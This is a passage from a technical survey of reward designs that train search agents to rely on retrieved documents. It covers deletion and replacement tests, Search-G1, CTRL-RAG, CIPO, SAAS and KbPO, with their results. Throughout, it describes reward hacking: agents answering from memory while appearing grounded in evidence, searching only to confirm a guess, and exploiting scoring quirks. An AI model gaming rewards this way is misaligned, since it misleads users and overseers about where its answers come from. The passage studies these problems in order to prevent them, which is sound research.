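Most of the reduction came from showing the recalled facts separately, before any reward for matching was added. But some of that reduction may come from how the judge assesses answers. SOAR's prompt puts the recalled facts in the same information block as the documents, and the judge is instructed to count anything in that block as grounds for an answer. An answer from memory can therefore pass under SOAR and fail under Search-R1. This difference doesn't affect the fall from 6.75% to 4.05%, because recalled facts appear in the block both with and without the match reward.

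In the accuracy ablation, the full method averaged 33.3% exact match on four multi-hop datasets. Removing the match reward lowered the average to 31.9%, and also removing the separate sources lowered it to 29.4%. The match reward added only 1.4 points on average, and on MuSiQue the agent did slightly better without it.

Searching rose early in training and settled at about 1.6 calls per question. Huang and colleagues interpret the rise as a move away from memory. The rise alone can't establish this, because each call also returns recalled facts, and searching also rose in Jin and colleagues' run, which used a plain answer reward. The share of answers labelled external at each stage of training would be better evidence.

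In a more direct test of the incentive to rely on memory, Huang and colleagues chose 5% of the training questions, all of which the model could answer from memory, and replaced the correct evidence with misleading text, so that an agent did better on them by ignoring the documents. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose from 16.08% to 18.23%, and SOAR's rose from 4.05% to 4.38%. Average exact match fell by 3.9 points for Search-R1 and 1.9 for SOAR. The effect on fabrication is modest, but it shows that even a small share of questions that favour memory can change an agent's behaviour on other questions.

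### Scoring the documents themselves

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) score the documents an agent retrieves, without relying on the agent's own account of its evidence. They generated 14,000 training questions from known relations between entities and recorded which Wikipedia passages answer each part of a question. Software can then compare the retrieved documents with these passages, so remembered facts earn no reward however the agent presents them.

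The study compared three scores. Coverage is the share of subquestions for which the agent has retrieved all the required passages. Coverage with prerequisites counts a subquestion only if the agent has also found the evidence for the earlier ones it depends on. Answer match is 1 if any retrieved document contains the reference answer.

For example, one question asks for the dynasty of the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174. An agent's first search returned a passage identifying the monarch as Naratheinkha and another about Narathu, a king of the Pagan dynasty, but not the passage establishing that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Coverage is 2/3, but coverage with prerequisites is 1/3 because the passage about Narathu doesn't count until the agent finds the one linking the two kings.

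The simpler way to use these scores is to add them to the answer reward:

$$R = F_1 + 0.25 \times \text{retrieval score}$$

A correct answer from memory earns 1, while a correct answer after retrieving all the evidence earns 1.25. An agent that retrieves all the evidence but ignores it and answers correctly from memory also earns 1.25. Because retrieval adds at most 0.25, a completely wrong answer can never earn more than a fully correct one.

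The alternative gives credit to the particular search that found the evidence. At each search step, the training program compares how much new evidence each rollout found with the other rollouts for the same question. The advantage for the words of the query becomes

$$A_{\text{query}} = A_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,\frac{L}{n}\,\ell$$

where ℓ is the standardized amount of new evidence, L is the length of the whole tool call and n is the length of the query. Suppose the first searches in five rollouts add coverage of 2/3, 1/3, 0, 0 and 0. Then ℓ is about +1.57 for the best search, +0.45 for the next and −0.67 for the others. If the best search belongs to a rollout with a wrong answer and an advantage of −0.5, its query still has a positive advantage of at least 0.28. This addresses the problem that GRPO penalizes good searches along with the wrong answers that follow them.

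Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each combination.

| Retrieval score | Added to the whole rollout's reward | Credited to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

*F1 in percent, averaged over 3,197 questions from seven test sets. Training on the answer alone gave 51.25.*

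All six combinations beat the answer reward alone. The best gained 3.1 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were selected, but many of the differences between combinations are too small to rank them.

Shuffling credit among rollouts for the same question at the same step tests whether the credit has to go to the right search. Shuffling lowered F1 from 54.34% to 52.22% with coverage and from 53.51% to 50.39% with answer match. The 50.39% is below the result for the answer reward alone, so misplaced credit can hurt performance.

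They also tried giving retrieval credit only in groups where every answer had the same score, which otherwise give GRPO no training signal. With coverage, this produced an F1 of 52.07%. Giving credit only in the other groups produced 54.02%, nearly as high as with credit in all groups. He and colleagues may therefore have lost little by filtering out questions with uniformly wrong answers, although the comparison is rough because restricting the credit also reduced its total amount.

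Two other 2026 methods, STAMP and GDCR, combine document checks with citations. As Huang and colleagues describe it, STAMP compares cited evidence with a reference graph and credits the search that first found that evidence. GDCR rewards newly retrieved and cited entities according to their distance from the answer in a graph. Unlike the formula above, neither method can turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward for the search that preceded it, because both scale this credit by the outcome advantage.

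To see what each agent had learned, Huang and colleagues ran the answer-only agent and the best coverage agent on 1,200 held-out questions. The answer-only agent searched almost as often as the coverage agent, averaging 2.45 searches per question compared with 2.55, but it found none of the annotated evidence on 616 questions. The coverage agent found none on 551 questions, and its average coverage was 32.0%, up from 27.5% for the answer-only agent. So rewarding coverage mostly helped the agent find more evidence with about the same number of searches.

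The coverage agent showed little sign of making better use of what it found. When the two agents had retrieved the same share of the evidence, its answers were not consistently better. This comparison is rough because the questions at each level of coverage differed between the agents, but the result fits the design of the reward, which depends on the documents retrieved and not on whether the agent used them.

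## Rewards that compare answers with and without documents

To find out whether an agent used its documents, researchers can remove or alter them and see whether the agent's answer changes. If it does, the agent relied on the documents. Several recent methods use this test as a reward, whereas Proof-of-Use tests only the agent's verdict on the passages.

### Deleting evidence and replacing facts

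In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the retrieved passages and has the agent answer again. Suppose an agent searched for the date of William IV's death and answered 20 June 1837. If it gives the same date without the passages, it didn't need them. It may still have used them, because it could have both remembered the date and read it.

A replacement test puts memory and evidence in conflict. The experimenter changes the date in the passages to, say, 4 March 1841, and checks whether the agent gives the old date, the new date or something else. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) used an early form of this test and summarized the results as a memorization ratio:

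$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here p_o is the number of questions on which the model gave the original answer, and p_s the number on which it gave the substitute. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the model may never have known the original answer, so a low ratio doesn't always mean that the model disregarded what it had memorized. The ratio also leaves out every answer that matches neither the original nor the substitute.

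The substitute answer also has to be plausible. When the 2021 experiments replaced a number or date with a name, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data, possibly just because a name was clearly the wrong kind of answer.

A bigger problem is the text the agent has already written. Before answering, an agent often notes facts from the passages in its reasoning, such as that William IV died on 20 June 1837. If the experimenter deletes the passages but keeps that note, the answer will probably stay the same even though it came from the documents. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, measured how much earlier text can affect answers by taking wrong answers that models had given without documents and putting them back into the conversation as confident earlier replies. This made a 30-billion-parameter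 Nemotron model 16.1 percentage points less accurate, although the passages supplied with the question contained the correct answer.

Another difficulty is that the effect of deleting one document depends on the rest of the search. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) removed one document at a time from an agent's search results and replayed the rest of the rollout. In one example, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. Without that passage, the agent couldn't search for the party. A later passage gave the party, but removing it changed nothing because the agent had already read the fact elsewhere.

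Mukhopadhyay and colleagues judged whether a document helped the agent by looking at the agent's answer, its next query and its number of turns. By this measure, 36% of documents helped the agent but did not help a model that saw only that document and the question. Removing a document raised the F1 of the final answer by about 2 points on average, so many of the differences may be random disturbances of the rollout rather than reliance that the single-document test missed.

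If removing documents changes a model's answer, that doesn't prove the model relied on them either. When *LiveBrowseComp* removed the supporting documents from the index, six models answered an average of 6.2% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without any tools. A deletion test would count many of those lost answers as signs that the models relied on the documents, although the models could have given them from memory.

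Deleting documents also shortens the model's input, which can affect its output. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a search by comparing the retrieved documents with a substitute context. Trained models averaged 43.0% exact match when the substitute was a random set of documents and 40.3% when it was empty. The paper attributes this gap to the difference in length.

If an agent gives the same answer after a fact in its documents is replaced with a plausible alternative, that is fairly good evidence that it ignored the fact. A changed answer is weaker evidence that the agent used the documents properly.

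### The Search-G1 reward

Cheng and colleagues built the deletion test into Search-G1 in August 2026. They run the tests on 300 separate questions and train two small classifiers to predict the results from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes its next word. This avoids repeating every training rollout without its documents, which would require up to one extra answer per rollout.

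The necessity predictor uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any search, to estimate b, the probability that the model can answer correctly without documents. Retrieval necessity is then 1 − b. Its training labels come from the model's closed-book answers.

The reliance predictor uses the hidden state at the end of the finished answer to output d, the estimated probability that the answer would change if the retrieved passages were removed. Its labels come from deletion tests that keep the agent's reasoning in place, which can hide reliance on the passages. To check this, Cheng and colleagues also ran the tests with the reasoning deleted. The two versions agreed on about 95% of answers, and the share of Natural Questions answers classed as reliant rose only from 72.4% to 74.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Keeping the reasoning therefore seems to have hidden little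 reliance in these rollouts.

With the weights used in training, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.6\,d\,(1-b) - 0.02\,c & \text{if correct after searching}\\ 1 + 0.5\,b & \text{if correct without searching}\\ 0.05 & \text{if wrong}\\ -0.1 & \text{if the output is invalid}\end{cases}$$

where c is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise. Every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. A correct answer after a search earns more than a correct direct answer to the same question when

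$$0.6\,d\,(1-b) - 0.02\,c > 0.5\,b$$

For a single search with d = 1, this holds as long as b is below about 0.55. With d = 0.5, b has to be below 0.375. If the answer doesn't depend on the documents at all, searching never earns more.

The following table compares a question the model probably can't answer from memory with one it probably can.

| Rollout | Reward at b = 0.2 | Reward at b = 0.8 |
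|---|---|---|
| Correct, one search, d = 0.9 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Correct, three searches, d = 0.9 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| Correct, one search, d = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Correct, no search | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An agent that searches and then answers from memory gets a lower reward than one that answers directly, even on the harder question. By contrast, R-Search and the sufficiency reward can both give a higher reward for that kind of needless search.

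GRPO cancels the effect of the necessity score when all the rollouts for a question are correct and contain one search each. Their rewards then differ only in d, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 0.6(1 − b). As a result, training pushes the model to depend on documents just as strongly for a fact it knows as for one it doesn't. The necessity score matters only when the group also contains direct answers, wrong answers or different search costs.

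### Why the predictors need refitting

A predictor fitted at the start of training can become inaccurate as training continues. The model may learn or forget facts, which changes the correct value of b. It may also start to search and reason differently. Each update also changes the hidden states, so a pattern that once indicated reliance may later indicate something else.

Cheng and colleagues measured the predictors by AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In their main check, the reliance predictor reached 0.959 on Natural Questions and 0.871 on 2WikiMultiHopQA for the smaller model. Response length alone gave 0.557 and 0.574, so length doesn't explain the predictor's results.

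By training step 150, predictors that they had never refitted were little better than guessing.

| Predictor | Model | Never refitted | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence reliance | 3B | 0.589 | 0.878 |
| Evidence reliance | 7B | 0.608 | 0.891 |
| Retrieval necessity | 3B | 0.482 | 0.786 |
| Retrieval necessity | 7B | 0.501 | 0.804 |

*AUC on 2WikiMultiHopQA at step 150. 3B and 7B are models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.*

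Changes in the hidden states probably account for much of the decline. Between steps 25 and 75, the number of calibration questions that the smaller model could answer without documents rose only from 115 to 122 out of 300, although the model may have become able to answer some questions and unable to answer others.

The standard schedule refits both predictors every 25 updates. Producing new labels increases the number of answers the model generates by at most about 12%.

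### Training without the reliance term

To evaluate the trained agents, Cheng and colleagues used a replacement test rather than the deletion test behind the reward. They took correct answers that followed a search, replaced the answer wherever it appeared in the retrieved documents, and had the model answer again. Their grounding score gives 1 if the new answer follows the replacement, 0.6 if it changes to something else, and 0.3 if it stays the same. Correct direct answers automatically get 1, and the final score is the average.

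They then retrained the agents on 2WikiMultiHopQA with parts of the method missing.

| Version | Exact match, 3B | Grounding, 3B | Searches, 3B | Exact match, 7B | Grounding, 7B | Searches, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.8 | 0.972 | 2.81 | 47.5 | 0.978 | 2.50 |
| No reliance term | 35.4 | 0.797 | 1.99 | 46.3 | 0.829 | 1.80 |
| No direct-answer bonus | 35.2 | 0.915 | 2.95 | 45.1 | 0.936 | 2.61 |
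| No necessity factor for searched answers | 34.7 | 0.877 | 3.12 | 44.4 | 0.897 | 2.76 |
| No repeated-search penalty | 33.8 | 0.920 | 3.58 | 44.9 | 0.934 | 3.14 |
| Predictors never refitted | 35.7 | 0.906 | 3.23 | 46.6 | 0.922 | 2.85 |

*Exact match in percent; searches per question. Each figure is the average of four training runs.*

Removing the reliance term cut searching by almost a third at both model sizes and caused the largest drop in grounding. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger one.

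The grounding scores can be converted into shares of answers, because each answer that doesn't follow the replacement loses 0.4 to 0.7 points. A score of 0.797 therefore means that 29% to 51% of the smaller model's correct answers didn't follow the replacement. For the full method, the range is 4% to 7%.

This is more direct evidence about document use than the drop in He and colleagues' ablation, because it comes from counting searches and altering documents. Judged by accuracy alone, the reliance term would have seemed hardly to matter. Increasing the term's weight also mostly increased the number of searches. With weights of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the smaller model made 1.99, 2.84, 2.81 and 3.38 searches per question, and its grounding score was higher with every positive weight than with a weight of 0.

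But the ablation doesn't show what a plain answer reward would do. Without the reliance term, the reward still includes a bonus of up to 0.5 for answering directly and a penalty for repeated searches. Only the higher accuracy that searching may bring offsets them. One would expect agents to search less under such a reward, and they still searched about twice per question.

Some other results also make small differences hard to interpret. Raising the repeated-search penalty from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the smaller model's searches from 2.81 to 3.57, almost as much as removing the penalty did. Refitting the predictors every 10 updates gave an exact match of 33.3%, lower than never refitting them did. Cheng and colleagues also chose the full method's settings partly for their high grounding score on validation questions, which gave the full method an advantage over the ablated versions.

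The level of the grounding score is also doubtful. A separate check on 1,024 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA excluded direct answers, and the smaller Search-G1 agent scored 0.655. For this to be consistent with the overall score of 0.972, about 92% of the agent's correct answers would have to be direct. That is hard to reconcile with an agent that searches nearly three times per question, or even with the 1.58 searches per question counted in this check.

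A human evaluation supports the reliance term more firmly because it used no altered documents or predictors. For each version of the 3-billion-parameter agent, annotators judged whether the retrieved evidence supported 180 correct answers given after a search. They found no adequate support for 18.3% of the answers from the version without the reliance term, compared with 5.0% for the full method. The share with full support was 45.0% without the term and 73.3% with it.

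A reward from an external judge worked nearly as well. Cheng and colleagues tested agents on 600 questions from Natural Questions, giving full credit for correct answers that were either direct or fully supported and half credit for those that were partially supported. Search-G1 scored 36.0%, and an agent trained with GPT-5 as the judge of its evidence scored 35.5%.

### The baseline that kept searching

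In the same study, Cheng and colleagues found evidence against the idea that rewarding answers makes agents neglect the documents they retrieve. They trained their own version of Search-R1 and compared it with an untrained agent that had the same search tool.

| Agent, Natural Questions | Searches, 3B | Answer unchanged, 3B | Searches, 7B | Answer unchanged, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted to search | 2.22 | 6.9 | 2.17 | 6.1 |
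| Search-R1 | 3.28 | 4.9 | 3.09 | 4.6 |
| Search-G1 | 2.09 | 3.4 | 1.86 | 2.8 |

*Searches per question. "Answer unchanged" is the percentage of correct searched answers that stayed the same after the replacement of the key fact.*

The Search-R1 agents searched more than the untrained ones and kept their original answers less often, even though they got no reward for relying on evidence. They also had an incentive to skip the search, because this version added a fixed bonus of 0.5 for correct direct answers.

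With that bonus, a correct direct answer earned 1.5 and a correct searched answer earned 1, so direct answering earned more reward on average whenever its success rate was more than two-thirds of the rate with search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model answered 21.2% of questions correctly without search and 23.8% with it. Direct answers therefore initially earned more on average, about 0.32 compared with 0.24, yet the trained agent made 3.40 searches per question, up from 2.95.

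The agent kept searching despite an incentive to skip the search. One possible reason is that searching was clearly better on some questions, which the average doesn't show. Another is that training can reinforce direct answers only if the agent tries them.

The replacement results are less certain than the search counts. On the 1,024-question check without direct answers, Search-R1 had a grounding score of 0.534, compared with 0.608 for the untrained agent. An average score below 0.6 is possible only if some answers stayed the same, and 0.534 means that at least 22% did. On the full 2WikiMultiHopQA set, the reported share of unchanged answers was 5.8%. The two measurements are difficult to reconcile and lead to different conclusions about whether training made the agent more responsive to its documents.

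In the human evaluation, 17.2% of Search-R1's correct answers lacked support, compared with 21.1% for the untrained agent. With only 180 answers from each agent, that difference could be due to chance. There is no sign here that training on answers made support worse, but both agents did much worse than Search-G1.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

CTRL-RAG and CIPO measure how much the documents raise the probability of text the model has already written. This detects smaller effects than checking whether the answer changes, and it doesn't require the model to answer again.

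Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, trained models that receive their documents together with the question, so the model never has to decide whether to search. Let S be the log-probability of a response given all the documents. The training program removes each supporting document in turn and finds the one whose absence lowers the log-probability most. If S⁻ is the log-probability without that document, the evidence reward for a response of T tokens is

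$$R_{\text{evidence}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S - S^-}{\sqrt{T}} & \text{if } S - S^- > 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, if removing a passage lowers the log-probability of a 100-token response from −40 to −65, the reward is 25/10 = 2.5. The program then rescales the rewards within each group to between 0 and 1 and sets them to 0 for wrong answers.

This rule is stricter than Search-G1's. A correct answer that doesn't depend on any document earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, whereas Search-G1 would give it about 1. That may be reasonable when the supplied documents contain the answer, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can penalize a model for correctly contradicting a wrong document.

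Without the division by √T, the model learned to write long, repetitive responses until it hit the length limit, because each extra token could add to the difference. Dividing by T rather than √T kept responses from growing but slowed learning.

An 8-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering averaged 85.0% accuracy over seven test sets when trained with the combined reward, compared with 83.6% when trained with a correctness reward alone. On PRGB, a test that replaces facts with placeholders so that the model can't answer from memory, it scored 89.4% with the combined reward and 86.7% with the correctness reward.

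Tan and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without documents. Their final model answered 83.8% of questions correctly with documents and 27.9% without, while a publicly available model of similar size scored 72.0% and 29.1%. Their model's gap is larger almost entirely because it answers more questions correctly with documents. This shows that it reads documents better, but not that it stopped relying on memory for questions it could already answer without them.

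CIPO, from August 2026, applies a similar comparison to agents that search. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, score the reasoning and query that follow each set of search results. If this next step has m tokens, its evidence score is

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\left[\log P(\text{next step} \mid \text{results visible}) - \log P(\text{next step} \mid \text{results hidden})\right]$$

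The program hides the results by blocking the model's attention to them while leaving the text in place. This keeps the length the same, which avoids the problem with empty contexts in *IG-Search*. Scoring the step immediately after the results also limits how much of them the agent can already have copied into its reasoning. The score doesn't cover the final answer, which has a separate reward.

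Guo and colleagues trained with each reward alone and with both. They used GPT-5.5 to judge whether rollouts relied on evidence that supported the reference answer or on irrelevant evidence.

| Reward | F1, 3B | Supporting evidence, 3B | Irrelevant evidence, 3B | F1, 7B | Supporting evidence, 7B | Irrelevant evidence, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 33.6 | 18.6 | 12.4 | 37.2 | 21.9 | 11.3 |
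| Evidence only | 39.3 | 43.8 | 31.7 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 28.9 |
| Both | 45.6 | 55.2 | 10.6 | 50.4 | 60.7 | 9.1 |

*F1 in percent, averaged over seven test sets. The evidence columns give the percentage of rollouts that relied on each kind.*

With the evidence reward alone, the agents relied more on useful passages but also much more on useless ones. Any passage that changes the next step can raise the score, whether or not it helps. Adding the answer reward made the agents more selective.

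The gain over an answer reward is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The answer-only figures are identical to those for Search-R1 in the study's main results, but in another comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 42.9% with GRPO. That is about the same as with the evidence reward alone, but 7.5 points below the combination.

The choice of what to hide also affects performance. When Guo and colleagues hid only unhelpful passages to calculate the score, the smaller model's F1 fell to 34.5%, and 45.3% of its rollouts relied on irrelevant evidence. Hiding a random part of the context gave an F1 of 38.2%.

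GPT-5.5 also classified each rollout by whether its conclusion came mainly from retrieved evidence or from prior knowledge. Among correct answers, 70.2% came mainly from retrieved evidence with CIPO, compared with 59.4% with IGPO, which rewards searches that make the correct answer more probable. The share that came mainly from prior knowledge rose during IGPO's training and fell during CIPO's. This is some of the clearest evidence that rewarding progress towards the answer can increase reliance on memory, although it depends on GPT-5.5's classifications rather than a test that altered the documents.

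CIPO's score can still reward an agent for confirming a guess. An agent that would have answered Paris without searching may find a passage that supports this answer. The passage makes a sentence such as "the results confirm that it was Paris" much more probable, so the score is high even though the agent didn't need the search to reach its answer.

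## When answering without a search is the right choice

An agent that answers "Who wrote the Harry Potter books?" without searching has probably done nothing wrong. A search costs time and money, and the results can mislead the model. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tracks questions that a 4-billion-parameter agent answered correctly at step 20 of GRPO training. By step 240, the agent searched more on these questions and got some of them wrong, which the paper attributes to misleading search results.

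A direct answer is efficient recall rather than a reward hack when three conditions hold. The fact should be unlikely to have changed since the model learned it. The current model should answer the question correctly about as often without documents as with them, which researchers can check by having it answer several times with search disabled. The user also shouldn't need a source. A search then adds little except delay and computation. If any condition fails and the reward still favours skipping the search, doing so is a reward hack that leaves the user worse off.

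A correct answer given without a search can come from knowledge or luck. A model that recalls the date of Queen Victoria's accession, 20 June 1837, in nine attempts out of ten doesn't need to look it up, while a model that produces the date once in ten attempts was lucky. A historian who has to cite a source needs the search in both cases.

### An agent trained to search less

*MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, June 2025) was an early attempt to teach an agent to search only when needed. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. The agent could look up the image or write a text query, with at most two searches per question. A correct answer earned less if the agent had searched at all. The stated penalty factor is 0.1. If this means a 10% deduction, a correct answer earned 0.91 with a search and 1 without one, including a small format reward. Read literally,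 the formula gives only 0.19 after a search, but the agent's rewards stayed close to those of a version without the penalty, which suggests a 10% deduction. With that deduction, answering directly earns more on average only if it is correct more than 90% as often as searching.

Wu, Deng and colleagues deliberately mixed about 3,400 questions that required a search with 1,600 that didn't in their training set. After training, the agent answered a larger share of questions correctly without searching on both test sets where they examined this. They interpret the increase as better use of the model's internal knowledge. But the share would also rise if the agent recalled no more than before and only stopped looking up what it already knew. Closed-book tests before and after training would show which happened, though either change would reduce searching.

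The trained agent averaged 54.6% accuracy over five test sets and used 67% of its available searches. The untrained model scored 51.6% with a fixed procedure that always searched twice. The trained agent searched more where its knowledge was more likely to be out of date. It used 88.5% of its available searches on a test set with images from recent news, and 42.5% on SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions.

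When the researchers removed either the penalty or the balanced mix of questions, the agent soon used nearly all its available searches, so their result is not evidence that an answer reward alone teaches agents to skip searches. The mix matters because an agent can't learn when to answer directly if every training question requires a search. Some developers deliberately train on only such questions. Li and colleagues report that DeepResearcher's developers dropped every question the untrained model could answer correctly within ten attempts. That prevents training from rewarding recall, but it also gives the agent no practice in deciding that a search is unnecessary.

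### Why a fixed charge can backfire

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, found that an answer reward led their agent to search too much. By step 50, almost every rollout included a search. The share of searches that came after the agent already had sufficient evidence kept rising during training and approached 50%. (On the test sets, this share was only 13–16% for agents trained on the answer alone.)

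Subtracting a fixed penalty for every search discourages unnecessary searches, but it also discourages useful ones that raise the success rate by less than the total penalty. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each search carries a penalty of 0.05, and three searches raise the success rate on a hard question from 10% to 20%. The expected reward is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 with searching and 0.10 without it, so training favours answering without a search, even though searching is more likely to succeed. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the expected reward with searching is 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17, so training favours searching.

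GRPO makes the problem worse when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose five wrong rollouts made 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 searches. Their advantages are +1.41, +0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41, however small the penalty for each search, because normalization cancels its size, just as it cancels the weight of the sufficiency reward. The agent therefore learns to search less on questions it can't yet answer, which are often the ones where it most needs to learn to search.

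When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, searches fell sharply, accuracy was lower than with the answer reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250. They blame the loss of necessary searches. That is plausible, but a general breakdown of training can also stop an agent from searching, so this run alone doesn't establish the cause.

Chen and colleagues tested OTC-PO, which rewards tool productivity, the number of correct answers per tool call. Compared with Search-R1, it cut a 4-billion-parameter agent's searches per multi-hop question from 3.16 to 2.06, and exact match fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. On single-hop questions, searches fell from 1.41 to 1.02 while exact match stayed at about 55%. The agent had apparently learned to stop after one or two searches, which is efficient when a question needs one fact but too early when it needs several linked facts.

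### Comparing rollouts with and without search

*SAAS* penalizes only searches that the current model doesn't seem to need. For each training question, the model produces four rollouts with search disabled and four with search enabled. If at least two of the four answers without search are correct, the method labels the question as needing no search. If none of them is correct but at least one search-enabled rollout is, it labels the question as needing search. It leaves all other questions undetermined. Search-G1's necessity score estimates much the same need for search from the model's hidden states.

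With N as the number of searches in a rollout, the reward is

$$R = F_1 - \begin{cases} 0.05\,N & \text{if fully correct and no search needed}\\ 0.05\,\max(0,\,N-N_{\min}) & \text{if fully correct and search needed}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where N_min is the smallest number of searches in any correct search-enabled rollout for that question. If the best rollout needed two searches, a correct rollout with four earns 0.90. Wrong answers pay no charge, which avoids the problem with groups of wrong answers.

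Because the gate applies the search penalty only to fully correct answers, a partly correct answer can earn more than a fully correct one. On a question labelled as needing no search, a fully correct answer after five searches earns 0.75, while a partly correct answer such as "June 1837" earns 0.80 after any number of searches.

The labels have to come from the current model because its knowledge changes during training. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions the model could answer without a search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. They trained in two stages, using only the F1 reward until validation performance stopped improving and then adding the penalties. The table gives their results for a 3-billion-parameter model.

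| Version | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with answer reward only | 46.5 | 2.26 |
| SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 |
| Charges from the start of training | 40.9 | 0.95 |
| Labels from the untrained model | 42.8 | 1.07 |
| One correct closed-book answer enough | 43.1 | 1.05 |
| Three required | 43.7 | close to 1.13 |
| Four required | 43.0 | close to 1.13 |

*Accuracy in percent, as judged by GPT-4, averaged over seven test sets.*

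SAAS halved searches and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut searches by two-thirds, from 2.94 to 0.97, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 48.7%. The paper's claim that this does not compromise accuracy is slightly generous. The larger model's accuracy did not fall on TriviaQA, a set of mostly single-hop trivia questions, but it fell by 4.0 points on HotpotQA and 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. OTC-PO showed the same pattern more strongly.

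Requiring three or four correct closed-book answers exempts more questions from the search penalty, so the agent should behave more like the one trained on the answer alone, which scored 46.5%. It scored 43–44%, which is puzzling. If this reflects variation between training runs, the 3-point drop from using old labels may also be partly chance. The 4.9-point drop from penalizing search too early is more convincing, and it makes sense, since an agent that hasn't yet learned to use search gains little from it and can easily learn to avoid it.

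The labelling rule also ignores how well the agent does with search. If two of four closed-book answers and all four search-enabled answers are correct, the method still labels the question as needing no search, even though searching doubled the success rate. A model that guesses between two options will also get at least two of four right 69% of the time. Comparing the two success rates would suit the rule's purpose better, but the comparison would be noisy with only four rollouts of each kind.

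Chen and colleagues also compare rollouts with and without search, but they don't change the reward. Alongside ordinary GRPO, they train the model to imitate one selected rollout per question. If any closed-book rollouts are correct, the model imitates one of them. If only rollouts with search are correct, it imitates the one with the fewest searches. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised exact match on multi-hop questions from 45.4% to 46.8% and cut the average number of searches from 3.16 to 2.60.

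Such training can easily go too far. In their ablation, removing the examples of necessary searches left only direct answers to imitate, and exact match dropped to 43.6%, below plain GRPO. The test of knowledge is also lenient, because one correct closed-book answer in eight attempts is enough to pass. A model with a 10% chance of answering each question correctly would pass on 57% of them.

### Other ways to estimate what the model knows

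Another approach, which needs less computation, uses the model's confidence while it searches. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced β-GRPO, which measures confidence as the lowest probability of any token in a rollout's search queries, including the markers around them. A correct answer after a search earns a reward of 1 if this value exceeds 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Continuing from a trained 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, β-GRPO reached an average exact match of 34.4%, compared with 30.9% for ordinary GRPO. A model trained with the confidence reward from the start failed to learn to search effectively.

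Query confidence measures the probability the model assigns to the words of its query, not whether it can answer the question correctly. The model that wrongly identified George III as the last Hanoverian king could have written its query about his death with high confidence. A good query could score low because it contains a rare name. β-GRPO doesn't apply the confidence test to correct answers given without a search, so a lucky guess gets the full reward.

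Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Within?*, combine two estimates in a method called KbPO. Certainty is the share of closed-book answers that match the reference, and a question counts as known if this is at least 60%. A separate score measures the quality of the retrieved text. Together they determine how the agent should answer:

| | Good search results | Poor search results |
|---|---|---|
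| **Answer known** | Combine both sources | Rely on memory |
| **Answer unknown** | Rely on the documents | Decline to answer |

A judge model checks which of these the agent did, and the reward goes up or down accordingly. The method also selects clear training examples by measuring how similar the closed-book answers are to one another.

Retrieval quality is known only after a search, so this scheme mostly teaches the agent which source to trust once it has searched. That may be why *KbSD* (2026), a later method built on the same four cases, still produces agents that search too much when they could have answered from memory. KbPO also measures certainty with a frozen copy of the model. Closed-book knowledge grew during SAAS training, which suggests that such measurements go out of date.

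The main results for KbPO are hard to interpret because the failure rate is 100% minus the F1 score and the share of questions refused. An agent that refused every question would have a failure rate of zero. On MuSiQue, the 3-billion-parameter agent had an F1 of only 13.0% and refused 25.6% of the questions, so its refusals lowered the failure rate more than its answers did. The ablation is better evidence because it uses F1 alone. Removing the reward for matching the four cases lowered average F1 over five test sets from 28.1% to 20.8%.

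An agent that can't recognize what it doesn't know will answer from memory when it shouldn't, so being able to decline matters for direct answers too. *BAPO* (2026), like Yang, Zeng and Li's experiment, shows that training for correctness can sharply reduce a model's "I don't know" replies.

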